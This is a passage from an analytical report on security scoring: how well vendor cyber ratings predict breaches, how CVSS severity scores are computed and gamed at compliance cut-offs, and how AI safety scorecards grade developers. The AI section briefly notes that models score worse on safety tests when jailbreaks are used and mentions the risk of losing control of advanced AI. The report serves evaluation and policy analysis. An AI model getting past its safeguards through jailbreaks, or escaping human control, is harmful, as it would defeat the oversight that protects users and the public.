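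Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, compared Bitsight's data on 365,000 organisations with its own records of incidents and claims. It found that Bitsight's overall rating and 13 of its component measures correlated with incidents, according to Intelligent Insurer's *New Marsh study finds link between cybersecurity incidents and ratings* (2022). Marsh McLennan chose the method, and Bitsight released the results. In a sample this large, a correlation can be statistically significant but too weak to help anyone choose a supplier.

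IHS Markit, which sells investors data derived from Bitsight's ratings, found a fairly consistent relationship between ratings and breaches in North America but a less consistent one in Europe. European companies rated more than 200 points below their industry's median had a breach in 0.27 percent of months. The rate was 0.26 percent for those more than 200 points above the median, although that figure was based on a single breach.

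### Five times as likely, and still unlikely

Poorly rated firms can have a much higher risk of a breach than well-rated firms and still have a low absolute risk. Suppose 1 percent of well-rated firms and 5 percent of poorly rated firms suffer a breach in a year. The poorly rated firms are five times as likely to suffer one, but 95 percent of them don't.

A customer who turns away 100 poorly rated suppliers therefore avoids about five breaches and loses 95 suppliers that would have had none. If the customer replaces them with 100 well-rated suppliers, it can still expect one breach. If nine in ten firms are well rated, most breaches happen at well-rated firms. Out of 10,000 firms, 90 of the 9,000 well-rated ones have a breach, compared with 50 of the 1,000 poorly rated ones.

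The same rating is much more useful to an insurer. If the average claim costs $100,000, the expected cost is $1,000 a year for a well-rated firm and $5,000 for a poorly rated one. An insurer with thousands of policies can charge accordingly without knowing which firms will have a breach.

Real differences may be smaller than in this example. Bitsight cites a study by the data company Verisk in which the chance of a breach was under 1 percent for organisations rated 700 or more and nearly 3 percent for those below 500. All these figures also depend on breaches coming to light, so a company that never notices an intrusion is counted as having had no breach.

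### What researchers found

In *Risky Business*, Edwards and colleagues compared individual faults with botnet infections. The paper is often cited as academic support for ratings, but it didn't test ratings or breaches. It also wasn't fully independent, because co-author Jacobs worked at Bitsight at the time and Bitsight supplied the data.

Infections were strongly correlated with file sharing, with a rank correlation of 0.73, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This makes sense because many shared files contain malware. The correlations between infections and faulty encryption settings, faulty certificates and risky services were only 0.13 to 0.18. Yet organisations with no infections had slightly more faulty encryption settings than those with some.

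Edwards and colleagues said they had not shown causation. An expired certificate is unlikely to let in a botnet, and they thought both problems probably came from poor security management in general. Bitsight was less cautious in its marketing, where Campanelli's *Research Paper Validates Security Ratings’ Correlation to Likelihood of Breach* presented their paper as evidence about breaches.

Choi and Johnson (2021), in *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches*, matched 257 American hospitals that had reported a breach between 2014 and 2019 with 331 similar hospitals that hadn't. To keep a breach from lowering the rating that was supposed to predict it, they replaced a hospital's ratings for the year after a breach with its rating from the month before the breach. Bitsight supplied the ratings but did not fund the study. Johnson had advised the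 company in its early days and still held options in it.

Each extra point on Bitsight's scale was associated with 0.6 percent lower odds of a breach, or about 45 percent lower odds for 100 points. The statistical model compared each hospital with itself in other years, so permanent differences between hospitals, such as size, can't explain the result. But hospitals that never had a breach don't contribute to this kind of estimate, so it comes only from the 257 that did.

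The study's headline probabilities are much less reliable. The abstract gives hospitals with low ratings a 14 to 33 percent chance of a breach in a year, while the main text gives 38 to 49 percent. For a rating of 400, the estimate was 38 percent, with a confidence interval from 2.5 to 74 percent. None of these numbers applies to an ordinary hospital, because the researchers selected hospitals because they had had a breach. Only about 1 percent of the roughly 4,800 hospitals they started from reported a breach each year.

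### Does raising a rating lower the risk?

SecurityScorecard weights each fault by how closely it correlates with breaches. In Sohval's 2024 list, a revoked certificate has a high breach risk, while a critical unpatched vulnerability in an internet-facing service has a low one. These weights can make sense for prediction even though an attacker can break in through the vulnerability and would struggle to do anything with the certificate. Few companies leave a revoked certificate in place, and those that do may be careless about everything else, whereas critical vulnerabilities are common even at well-run companies.

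A company might therefore replace the certificate first to improve its rating, even though patching the vulnerability would do more to prevent a breach. If enough companies set their priorities by the rating, the correlation will weaken, as Goodhart's law predicts. SecurityScorecard recalibrates its weights every quarter, which should help, but the new weights will also be based on correlations that can weaken in the same way.

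Choi and Johnson's comparison of each hospital with itself over time comes closest to testing whether a better rating brings fewer breaches, but a third factor could still cause both a low rating and a breach. For example, a hospital that merges with another may inherit badly configured servers that lower its rating and hundreds of untrained staff who cause a breach. Fixing the servers would restore the rating without reducing the risk from untrained staff. Many hospital breaches also come from lost or stolen devices and from staff looking at records they shouldn't, which internet scans can't prevent.

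Between 2014 and 2019, the average Bitsight rating rose from 592 to 637 for hospitals and from 613 to 647 for Fortune 1000 companies. Health data breaches reported to the US government nearly doubled, from 270 in 2015 to 510 in 2019. Attacks may have increased faster than defences improved, and the breach figures include organisations other than hospitals. Bitsight can also change its formula. The rise in ratings therefore isn't evidence that patients' data became safer, or that the ratings caused any improvement.

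A proper test would resemble the American spam experiment. Researchers would randomly choose some companies to receive their ratings, then count breaches at both those companies and the rest. Because breaches are rare, the test would need many companies. If 2 percent of companies normally have a breach in a year and ratings cut that by a fifth, each group would need about 20,000 companies for a good chance of detecting the difference.

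### When rating firms disagree

Hanad and colleagues cite Keskin and colleagues (2021) as evidence that rating firms often disagree about the same organisation. Keskin and colleagues invited ten firms to assess the University at Albany, and four agreed. The university received 57% of the maximum score from FICO, 60% to 63% from Bitsight, 68% from RiskRecon and 80% from ComplyScore.

The ratings differ partly because their scales differ. Bitsight's scale starts at 250 rather than 0, so the university's rating of 540 to 570 was only 45 to 49 percent of the way up. ComplyScore relies mostly on questionnaires and had given only a preliminary score. Bitsight and RiskRecon ranked the university fairly similarly against others in education, in the bottom 30 and bottom 20 percent respectively.

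Bitsight and RiskRecon also disagreed about whether the university had infected computers. Bitsight warned of probable botnet infections and spam, while RiskRecon gave the university 10 out of 10 in a category that covers current compromises. One case doesn't show how common such disagreements are, but CyberCompare, a procurement consultancy, also found significant differences when it asked several firms to scan the same test domain.

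Some disagreement comes from deciding which company owns which internet addresses. An audit commissioned by SecurityScorecard found that 94 percent of its address attributions were correct. At that rate, a company with 50 addresses on its record would have, on average, three that belong to someone else. The figure doesn't account for addresses that the firm failed to find. Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025), in *Scoring the Unscorables*, identify missing addresses as a weakness of scan-based ratings, along with a lack of data on many small and medium-sized companies.

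Even when a scan examines the right company's systems, it can report a flaw that isn't there. Black Kite usually identifies flaws from the version number of a company's software, but a supplier can fix a flaw without changing that number. In 2026 Black Kite checked one such finding more thoroughly. Of 2,902 AI suppliers whose software version suggested they were vulnerable to an attack called Rapid Reset, 963 were exposed, 1,059 had switched off the feature it targets, and Black Kite couldn't check the other 880. Rapid Reset works only against that feature, so version-based findings about other flaws may be more reliable.

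### The right to object

Companies began complaining about ratings they had never asked for and couldn't check. JPMorgan Chase's security chief objected that the methods were secret, according to Reuters' *US banks, corporations establish principles for cyber risk ratings firms* (2017). In June 2017, the bank and dozens of other companies backed the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Principles for Fair and Accurate Security Ratings* (2017), as did the ratings firms Bitsight, SecurityScorecard, FICO and RiskRecon.

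Under the principles, any company may see and challenge its rating, whether or not it is a customer. Rating firms should mark disputed ratings, validate their methods, give notice of changes and keep commercial relationships from influencing scores. They should not publicise an individual company's rating. This last rule largely prevents the publicity effect that Whinston's group expected, and leaves customers and insurers to apply the pressure.

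SecurityScorecard says that it handles disputes from anyone and normally gives at least 30 days' notice of changes, but moves faster for acute threats. It also accepts "compensating controls", meaning other protections a company has put in place against a fault. This is fair to a company whose defences a scan can't see, but unless SecurityScorecard checks the evidence carefully, it brings back some of the reliance on companies' own accounts that outside-in ratings were meant to avoid.

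Openness about the formula has a similar drawback. Companies want to know which repair would raise their rating and by how much, and SecurityScorecard offers a planning tool for this. Hanad and colleagues note that exact answers to enough of these questions would reveal the secret formula. They propose approximate predictions instead, which they tested on 5,188 sets of results from a commercial rating platform. Their method predicts how a repair will affect the score, so a company that uses it to find the easiest ways to gain points may still leave its most dangerous fault unrepaired.

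### Correcting the record or shrinking it

A successful dispute raises a company's rating without any change in its security. That isn't gaming if the original rating was wrong. The table separates corrections and repairs from ways a company could make its faults harder to find.

| What the company does | Effect on its rating | Effect on its security |
|---|---|---|
| Proves that a faulty server belongs to someone else | Rises | None, but the rating is more accurate |
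| Proves that it fixed a flaw without changing the version number | Rises | None, but the rating is more accurate |
| Shuts down a forgotten server | Rises | Improves |
| Hides the version number of unpatched software | May rise | Little or none |
| Moves weak servers to addresses that the rating firm doesn't connect with it | Rises | None |
| Adds ten well-configured servers that it doesn't need | Rises if the firm scores the share of servers with faults | None |

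Edwards and colleagues measured faults as a share of a company's servers. A company could lower that share by adding servers without faults. If two of its ten servers are faulty, adding ten sound ones cuts the rate from 20 percent to 10 percent, but an attacker can still get in through the same two.

Moving servers is the hardest case to judge, because companies have ordinary reasons to sell a division or hand their website to a contractor. A rating firm could ask whether an attacker who took over the server could still reach the company's data or its customers. If so, the server should stay on the company's record, whoever owns the address.

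Rating firms could find out how often companies narrow their scope in this way. They have records of every asset a company has asked them to remove, and could rescan a random sample a few months later to see who was using those assets.

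## Vulnerability severity scores (CVSS) used as compliance thresholds

Rating firms count unpatched software flaws against a company. Auditors and regulators check for them too, and most have used CVSS scores to decide which flaws an organisation has to fix and how soon. The scores come from a public formula maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. Publicly known flaws get an ID number in a shared catalogue called CVE. The National Vulnerability Database, run by the US standards agency NIST, lists them with their scores.

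A CVSS score measures the severity of a software flaw, so it is the same for every organisation that runs the software. An organisation can't improve the score by running its network better. Any gaming has to happen when somebody scores the flaw or when an organisation chooses which flaws to fix.

### How to get from eight answers to 9.8

To work out a base score, an assessor answers eight questions. Five are about the attack: where the attacker has to be, how hard the attack is, what privileges it needs, whether a user has to do something, and whether the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable software. The other three are about harm to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* gives a numerical weight to each answer.

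Suppose anyone on the internet can take complete control of a server, without an account and without a user doing anything. Each of the three harms is high, which has a weight of 0.56:

combined harm = 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.915

impact = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87.

The weights for a network attack, low complexity, no privileges and no user action are multiplied together:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89.

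The total is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. Scores of 9.0 or more are critical, 7.0 to 8.9 high, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 low.

If a second assessor thinks that a user has to click on a link first, the last weight falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and exploitability falls to 2.84. The total is then 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8, so the flaw is rated high instead of critical. The table shows how the original score changes when an assessor changes only one answer.

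| Changed answer | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | Critical |
| A user has to do something | 8.8 | High |
| The attacker needs an ordinary account | 8.8 | High |
| The attacker has to be on a neighbouring network | 8.8 | High |
| The attack is complex | 8.1 | High |
| The damage can spread to other systems | 10.0 | Critical |

According to Sophos, assessors using CVSS 4.0 now distinguish between a passive user, who might only visit a page, and an active one. They also rate harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems separately, instead of answering one question about whether damage can spread. These changes address two of the judgements that assessors find hardest, but assessors still have to make them.

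### A severe flaw can be a small risk

FIRST designed the base score to measure severity. It assumes a reasonable worst case and stays the same wherever the software runs. Risk also depends on how likely an attack is and what the organisation has to lose. A 9.8 flaw in a test server that holds no data may be a much smaller risk than a 6.5 flaw in a payroll system that criminals are already attacking.

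Organisations can adjust the base score for their own circumstances and current threats, and FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* encourages auditors to take these adjustments into account. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) and found that 70 percent wanted to adjust base scores, but only 55 percent did so at work. An auditor can look up a base score in seconds, but checking an adjustment requires understanding the organisation's network.

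### How the score became a rule

Businesses that take card payments have to scan their internet-facing systems at least every three months. According to PCI SSC, the card industry's standards council, a passing scan generally contains no flaw with a CVSS score of 4.0 or more. A single such flaw is enough to fail the scan, according to *PCI ASV CVSS Scoring Engine and Pass/Fail Gate*, documentation from the security firm Praetorian. A flaw scored 4.0 therefore has the same effect on the result as one scored 9.8.

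PCI SSC makes an exception for flaws that can only knock a system offline. Such a flaw can score 7.5, but the council tells scanning firms not to fail a business for it, because it doesn't expose card data.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, used the score to set deadlines for fixing flaws. *BOD 19-02*, a binding operational directive, gave civilian federal agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. In the worked example, deciding that a user has to click on a link would double the time allowed. CISA scanned the agencies' systems itself, sent their leaders a scorecard and asked for a written plan when an agency missed a deadline.

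CISA later acknowledged that the base score alone is "insufficient to drive prioritization". In 2021 it started a catalogue of flaws that attackers were known to have used, and told agencies to fix those first. *BOD 22-01* explains that attackers had publicly exploited fewer than 4 percent of all known flaws, and that they sometimes combined several lower-scoring flaws to get into a system. Attackers had used 42 percent of the exploited flaws on the day of disclosure and half within two days, so even a 15-day deadline would often have been too late.

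The catalogue also made the list of urgent work much shorter. In July 2022 it had 787 entries, compared with 56,342 flaws rated high or critical, according to CISA's presentation *Binding Operational Directive 22-01*. But CISA adds a flaw only when there is reliable evidence of an attack and a clear remedy, so attackers can exploit a flaw before it appears in the catalogue.

In June 2026, CISA combined the two directives into a new one that doesn't use CVSS scores to set deadlines. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) asks four questions instead:

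- Is the vulnerable system exposed to the public?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue of exploited flaws?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Would the attacker gain total or only partial control?

If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency has to fix it within three days and check whether an attacker has already got in. The table shows how the federal rules have changed.

| Directive | Flaws covered | Time allowed |
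|---|---|---|
| BOD 15-01 (2015) | Critical, on internet-facing systems | 30 days |
| BOD 19-02 (2019) | Critical or high, on internet-facing systems | 15 days if critical, 30 if high |
| BOD 22-01 (2021) | Known to be exploited | Usually two weeks, or six months for flaws numbered before 2021 |
| BOD 26-04 (2026) | All, sorted by the four questions | From three days to the next system upgrade |

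Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet the new deadlines. At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1 percent of flaws needed fixing within three days and 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, expected three-day deadlines to be common and doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. A law firm's alert, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic".

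The new questions, such as whether an attack can be automated, are also open to argument. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, tells providers to assume that an attack can be automated unless they have evidence otherwise, so a provider that wants more time has to justify it.

### Scores and real attacks

In *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013), Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci tested whether high scores identify the flaws that attackers use. They borrowed a method that medical researchers had used to link smoking to lung cancer. In place of patients, they studied flaws that the security company Symantec had recorded in real attacks. They compared these with flaws from the national database, a public collection of exploits, and attack kits sold on the black market. To make the groups comparable, they controlled for factors such as the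 year and the software affected, and drew 400 random samples for each comparison.

In the 2014 journal version, they concluded that fixing a flaw just because it had a high score was no better than picking flaws at random. A working exploit was a better guide, and a flaw's presence in a black-market kit was better still.

Symantec could record only the attacks its products detected, and the scores came from an older version of CVSS. Allodi and Massacci also proposed matching flaws on their effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Those effects are part of the score, so matching on them could make the score look less useful than it is.

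More recent studies often compare CVSS with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also publishes. EPSS uses machine learning to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its inputs include the flaw's age, online discussion of it, public exploit code and its CVSS metrics. FIRST updates the estimates daily.

A fair comparison of the two scores has to assume the same amount of patching work for each. Otherwise, a rule that flags half of all flaws will seem to catch more attacks than one that flags a tenth. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) used each score to select 5 percent of the flaws in a group. The table shows how many of the exploited flaws each selection included.

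| Group | Flaws chosen by each score | Exploited flaws in the group | Caught by CVSS | Caught by EPSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,919 | 40 | 5 | 16 |
| First quarter | 758 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

Choosing 5 percent at random would catch about two of the 40 exploited flaws in the 2025 group. CVSS did somewhat better, and EPSS did much better but still missed 24. In the smaller group, CVSS and EPSS differed little.

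CVSS did badly partly because so many flaws have the same score. In the 2025 group, 1,678 of the 1,919 flaws on the CVSS list were selected from those tied at 9.8, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule determined most of the list. Even the best possible selection from the tied flaws would have caught only nine of the 40. In the first-quarter group, a different tie-breaking rule could have put EPSS ahead.

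An EPSS score isn't a complete measure of risk either. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that it doesn't account for how much damage an attack would do or how well a particular organisation is protected. An organisation that patched only by EPSS might leave open a flaw that attackers rarely use but that would shut down a hospital. It might also fail to guard against a targeted attack on a product that few others run.

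Another alternative, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), does not produce a score. Users answer questions about exploitation, exposure and impact and get a recommended action, according to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026). A software maker and a company that runs the software can answer different questions. CISA's four questions in 2026 take a similar approach. Jonathan Spring, who helped develop SSVC and had criticised the CVSS formula as unjustified, was by then an adviser at CISA.

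### The same flaw, scored twice

Wunder and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to score four flaws each from a set of eight. The participants often disagreed about basic facts. For a flaw in Google's Chrome browser, about 70 percent thought the attack came over the network and 30 percent that it was local. They also disagreed about whether damage could spread beyond the vulnerable software. One participant compared asking ten people about this to "10 coin tosses", and the split was roughly 60 to 40 on all five flaws where the researchers examined the question.

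They also disagreed about a type of flaw that lets an attacker store malicious code on a web page, where it runs whenever someone visits. FIRST's examples treat visiting the page as a user action, but only 58 percent of the participants did. Suppose an attacker can exploit a flaw of this type without an account, and it can affect other systems and does limited harm to confidentiality and integrity but none to availability. It scores 6.1 if visiting counts as a user action and 7.2 if it doesn't. Under BOD 19-02, an agency would have had 30 days to fix the flaw if it scored 7.2, but no deadline if it scored 6.1.

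Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the same flaws. Although the flaws had not changed, 51 of the 118 repeated scores (43 percent) moved to a different severity band, 27 of them up and 24 down. The share of participants with at least one change was higher, at 68 percent, because each person had two chances to change.

Everyday scores are probably more consistent than those in the study, because the researchers chose flaws that experts had found hard to score, and the participants scored them alone from short descriptions. At work, about ten people on average take part in an assessment, and 55 percent of the participants said that colleagues always or often reviewed their scores. But more experience with CVSS didn't make people more accurate. Those who used the official documentation did better, but about 30 percent had never read it.

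Experts also disagree with the national database's severity ratings. Wunder and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Holm and Afridi, in which 384 participants scored flaws under an older version of CVSS. Their severity band differed from the database's in 38 percent of cases.

### Who wants a high score and who wants a low one

A researcher who finds a flaw may want a high score, because companies often pay larger rewards for more severe flaws and a critical discovery attracts more attention. The vendor has an incentive to score it low, since a low score worries fewer customers and reduces the pressure to release a fix quickly. Their scores can differ even when both are honest, because they can disagree about what counts as a reasonable worst case.

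Assessors can also choose the score they want first and then pick answers that produce it. One participant in the Wunder survey thought a minor weakness deserved a low score, so they "arbitrarily" answered that an attacker would need physical access. The participant was trying to correct a score that seemed too high, but a vendor could do the same to avoid a deadline.

Once a cut-off becomes a rule, patching teams also have an incentive to put flaws that score above it first. Suppose a team has time this week to fix either ten flaws scored 7.0 that nobody is attacking, or one difficult flaw scored 6.5 that criminals are using against similar companies. Fixing the difficult flaw would probably prevent more harm, but the compliance report would look better if the team fixed the other ten. The theory of cut-offs predicts that the team will fix the ten, and a manager who has to answer to an auditor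 may well insist on it.

### The curl project's refusal

The programmers who maintain curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet, refuse to give CVSS scores to security flaws in it. Curl runs in more than 20 billion installations, from phones to servers, and a flaw that is dangerous in one may be harmless in another. They instead rate each flaw on four levels, from low to critical, based on their knowledge of the code and how people use it. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, explains the policy in *CVSS is dead to us* (2025).

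When curl's developers publish a flaw without a CVSS score, CISA adds one. In December 2024, the developers announced a flaw that they considered low severity because it could be exploited only in unusual circumstances. CISA scored it 9.1, which is critical, and security websites began reporting a critical flaw in curl. Stenberg asked CISA to lower the score to 5.3, which he had managed to get from the CVSS calculator. Within ninety minutes, CISA changed it to 3.4.

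Within days, the flaw had been rated both critical and low, with a medium score suggested in between, although the code had not changed. Stenberg worried that many websites and security scanners would be slow to pick up the correction. He writes that some companies have contracts requiring them to deal with such alerts within a fixed number of days, and that some users have even deleted parts of their operating system to stop the alerts, which can remove a flaw but can also break the computer.

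Curl's developers considered submitting made-up scores to keep CISA from adding its own, but decided this would be close to lying. Other projects also object to the system. Stenberg reports that the Go programming language's security team has the same policy and problem, and that the Linux kernel's developers don't even publish severity levels.

Several readers replied that Stenberg was blaming the wrong thing. They argued that CISA had scored the flaw badly and that companies were supposed to adjust the base score to their own circumstances. A member of the group that maintains CVSS agreed that one score couldn't fit every platform and said the group was working on guidance for software like curl. The critics have a point about CISA's mistake, but a company gains little from adjusting the score if its contract refers only to the published one.

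### Looking for gaming at the cut-offs

A cluster of CVSS scores at a cut-off would be much harder to interpret than the cluster of inspection scores that pointed to lenient restaurant inspectors in Los Angeles. The eight answers that determine a CVSS score can be combined in 2,592 ways but produce at most 101 different scores, so ties are inevitable. The large group at 9.8 is well above the cut-off for critical, and nobody needs to raise a score that high to get a critical rating.

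Scores can cluster at 8.8, just below the critical band, even if vendors are not trying to avoid a 15-day deadline, because three different honest answers about a flaw can each lower its score from 9.8 to 8.8. Researchers would learn more by comparing a vendor's score with an independent assessor's score for the same flaw. If vendors were gaming the cut-off, their scores should fall just below 9.0 more often than the assessor's, and the gap should be larger where a rule depends on the score.

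There is some evidence that organisations patch to meet deadlines. CISA says the number of critical flaws older than 30 days fell substantially after its 2015 directive. FedTech (2019) reported that a senior official thought the shorter deadlines were working too. But CISA was evaluating its own programme, and it had also begun sending agencies regular reports and helping them with technical problems. The fall can't show how much the deadline itself contributed, or whether agencies had fewer break-ins.

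A better test would compare flaws scored just above and just below a cut-off. If agencies fixed flaws scored 7.0 or 7.1 much faster than those scored 6.8 or 6.9, the rule would probably be the reason. Researchers could then check whether agencies had become slower to fix exploited flaws below the cut-off.

Replacing severity with known exploitation as the threshold doesn't guarantee faster patching. According to Verizon figures quoted by CyberScoop, organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and the median time to fully fix one rose to 43 days. The figures include organisations other than federal agencies, most of which have no duty to follow the catalogue. Even federal agencies faced no penalty under the 2021 directive for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize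 Security Patches Based on Risk*.

### Why people keep using it

Most of the people Wunder and colleagues surveyed knew that CVSS scores were inconsistent, but about three-quarters still found the system useful. Security teams have to sort tens of thousands of new flaws a year, often before anyone knows whether attackers will use them. A rough score available early can be better than an accurate one that arrives after the attack. CISA still sees a place for CVSS in automated systems, which need information in a standard form.

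The CVSS formula is public, and assessors publish their answers along with the score. If one assessor gives a flaw 9.8 and another gives it 8.8, anyone can see from the answers that they disagree only about whether a user has to act, and can check who is right. A vendor that only calls a flaw "high" gives readers less basis for disputing the rating. One survey participant liked CVSS "for the questions it asks" but disliked the scoring.

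A scanner developer commenting on Stenberg's post called CVSS a terrible measure of severity, but said it was often the only one that software could reliably extract from a CVE record. The developer had tried to use curl's own severity levels, but they were missing from the central database. If that database included them in a standard form, scanners would have less reason to depend on CVSS.

This is a good argument for using CVSS to start sorting and discussing flaws, but a weaker one for using it as a pass mark, because an auditor who checks only whether a score is above 4.0 ignores the answers that show the disagreement.

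### The database stops giving second opinions

Until April 2026, NIST aimed to score every flaw in the National Vulnerability Database, even if the vendor or another organisation had already scored it. Submissions rose by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST processed almost 42,000 flaws in 2025, a record, but the backlog kept growing. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

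Since 15 April, NIST (2026) has not routinely added its own score when the organisation that submitted the flaw has provided one. It still lists every flaw, but prioritises three groups for full analysis. According to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026), these are flaws in CISA's catalogue, flaws that affect federal systems, and flaws in software the government considers critical. Anyone can ask NIST to score another flaw, but it will do so only as resources allow.

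Scores from other organisations, rather than the database's own staff, already made a large difference. When Martinuz and Ceravolo left them out, the number of exploited flaws that CVSS caught fell from five to one in the 2025 group and from four to none in the first-quarter group.

The change gives vendors more influence over the scores their customers see, and makes it harder to find out whether they misuse it. A vendor's 8.8 used to appear beside NIST's 9.8, so anyone could compare them, but now the vendor's score may be the only one. Payment-card scans could have a similar problem. Scanning firms have to use the database's score if there is one, but otherwise they calculate their own, and the business that wants to pass the scan is usually their customer.

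## How AI safety scorecards grade developers

Researchers can check CVSS scores against records of real attacks. No such records exist for the worst accidents AI might cause, so graders of AI developers look for things they believe would make those accidents less likely. Some examine what a company does, and others examine what it discloses, how its models behave or what it promises in its written policies.

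The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the broadest scope, covering company practices from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers.

SaferAI, a French risk-management non-profit, began in 2024 by rating companies on everything they had published. It now grades only their safety frameworks, the policies in which developers set out how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives two main reasons for the change. A research paper may describe something a company did only once, while a framework is a formal commitment. Grading everything also favours companies that publish a lot.

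Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a rubric for AI safety frameworks in 2024, with seven criteria graded from A to F, but didn't apply it to any company. Stelling and colleagues wanted to fill that gap, and used 65 narrower criteria of their own. Percentages from different graders are hard to compare. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Amazon's safety policy 58 percent in an earlier rapid review, while SaferAI gave Amazon's later framework 18 percent. The two graders assessed different documents against different criteria, so the lower score doesn't show that Amazon got worse.

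Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index grades companies on what they disclose about matters such as their training data and computing resources. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Stricter criteria or the addition of new companies could explain part of the fall. A high score doesn't mean a company is safe, because a developer could describe poor practices in detail.

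AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades models by how they respond to test prompts. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use. All the models did worse when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

Graders update some of these scorecards more often than others.

| Scorecard | What it grades | Most recent update or results |
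|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Company practice | July 2026 |
| SaferAI's ratings | Written safety frameworks | July 2026 |
| AI Lab Watch, by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman | Company practice | September 2025 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure | 2025 |
| AILuminate | Model behaviour | Results in Stanford HAI's 2026 report |
| Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung's rubric | Written safety frameworks | Proposed in 2024 without grades |

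### Inside the Summer 2026 index

For the fourth edition of its scorecard, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. It chose companies mainly by how capable their models were, and made sure to include some from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on how companies respond to serious incidents and on military use of their AI.

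The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026. They relied mostly on public material, such as technical reports, policies and news articles, and also sent each company a survey. The five companies that answered it, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, also received the five highest scores. Answering may have raised their scores by letting them describe practices that outsiders can't see, but companies with better practices may also have been more willing to answer.

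Seven outside reviewers, most of them university researchers, then read the evidence. Each gave every company one letter grade per domain, but only in the domains that matched their expertise. The institute gave them a definition of each grade. In the safety frameworks domain, for example, a C means the company has a basic framework without clear thresholds, and an F means it has no credible framework. These standards are absolute, so it is possible for all of the companies to get an A, or for none of them to.

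The reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averaged their grades to get each domain score, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score. An A was worth 4.0, a B 3.0 and so on down to 0 for an F, with steps of 0.3 or 0.4 for a plus or minus.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
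|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
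| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

Reviewers could often base their grades on plain facts. Only Anthropic published both its system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model) and a detailed description of how its models should behave. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had no safety framework of their own. xAI's F for current harms followed reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of children.

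The existential safety domain covers preparation for extreme risks, such as losing control of an AI system more capable than people. Reviewers thought even the three leading companies had no explicit strategy for this. Those companies scored above the rest because they had done more safety research and given more support to outside researchers.

Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it has. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each of the ten in information sharing would count for 1.7 percent of the overall score, and each of the four in existential safety would count for 4.2 percent.

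Averaging also lets good disclosure make up for a weak plan to prevent a catastrophe. Simoiu and colleagues instead gave each website the lowest of its category grades. Under that rule, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F.

### Recalculating the scores

An outsider who tries to calculate Anthropic's overall score from its six letters gets

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55,

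which is 0.11 less than the published 2.66. The letters for every other company also give too low a score.

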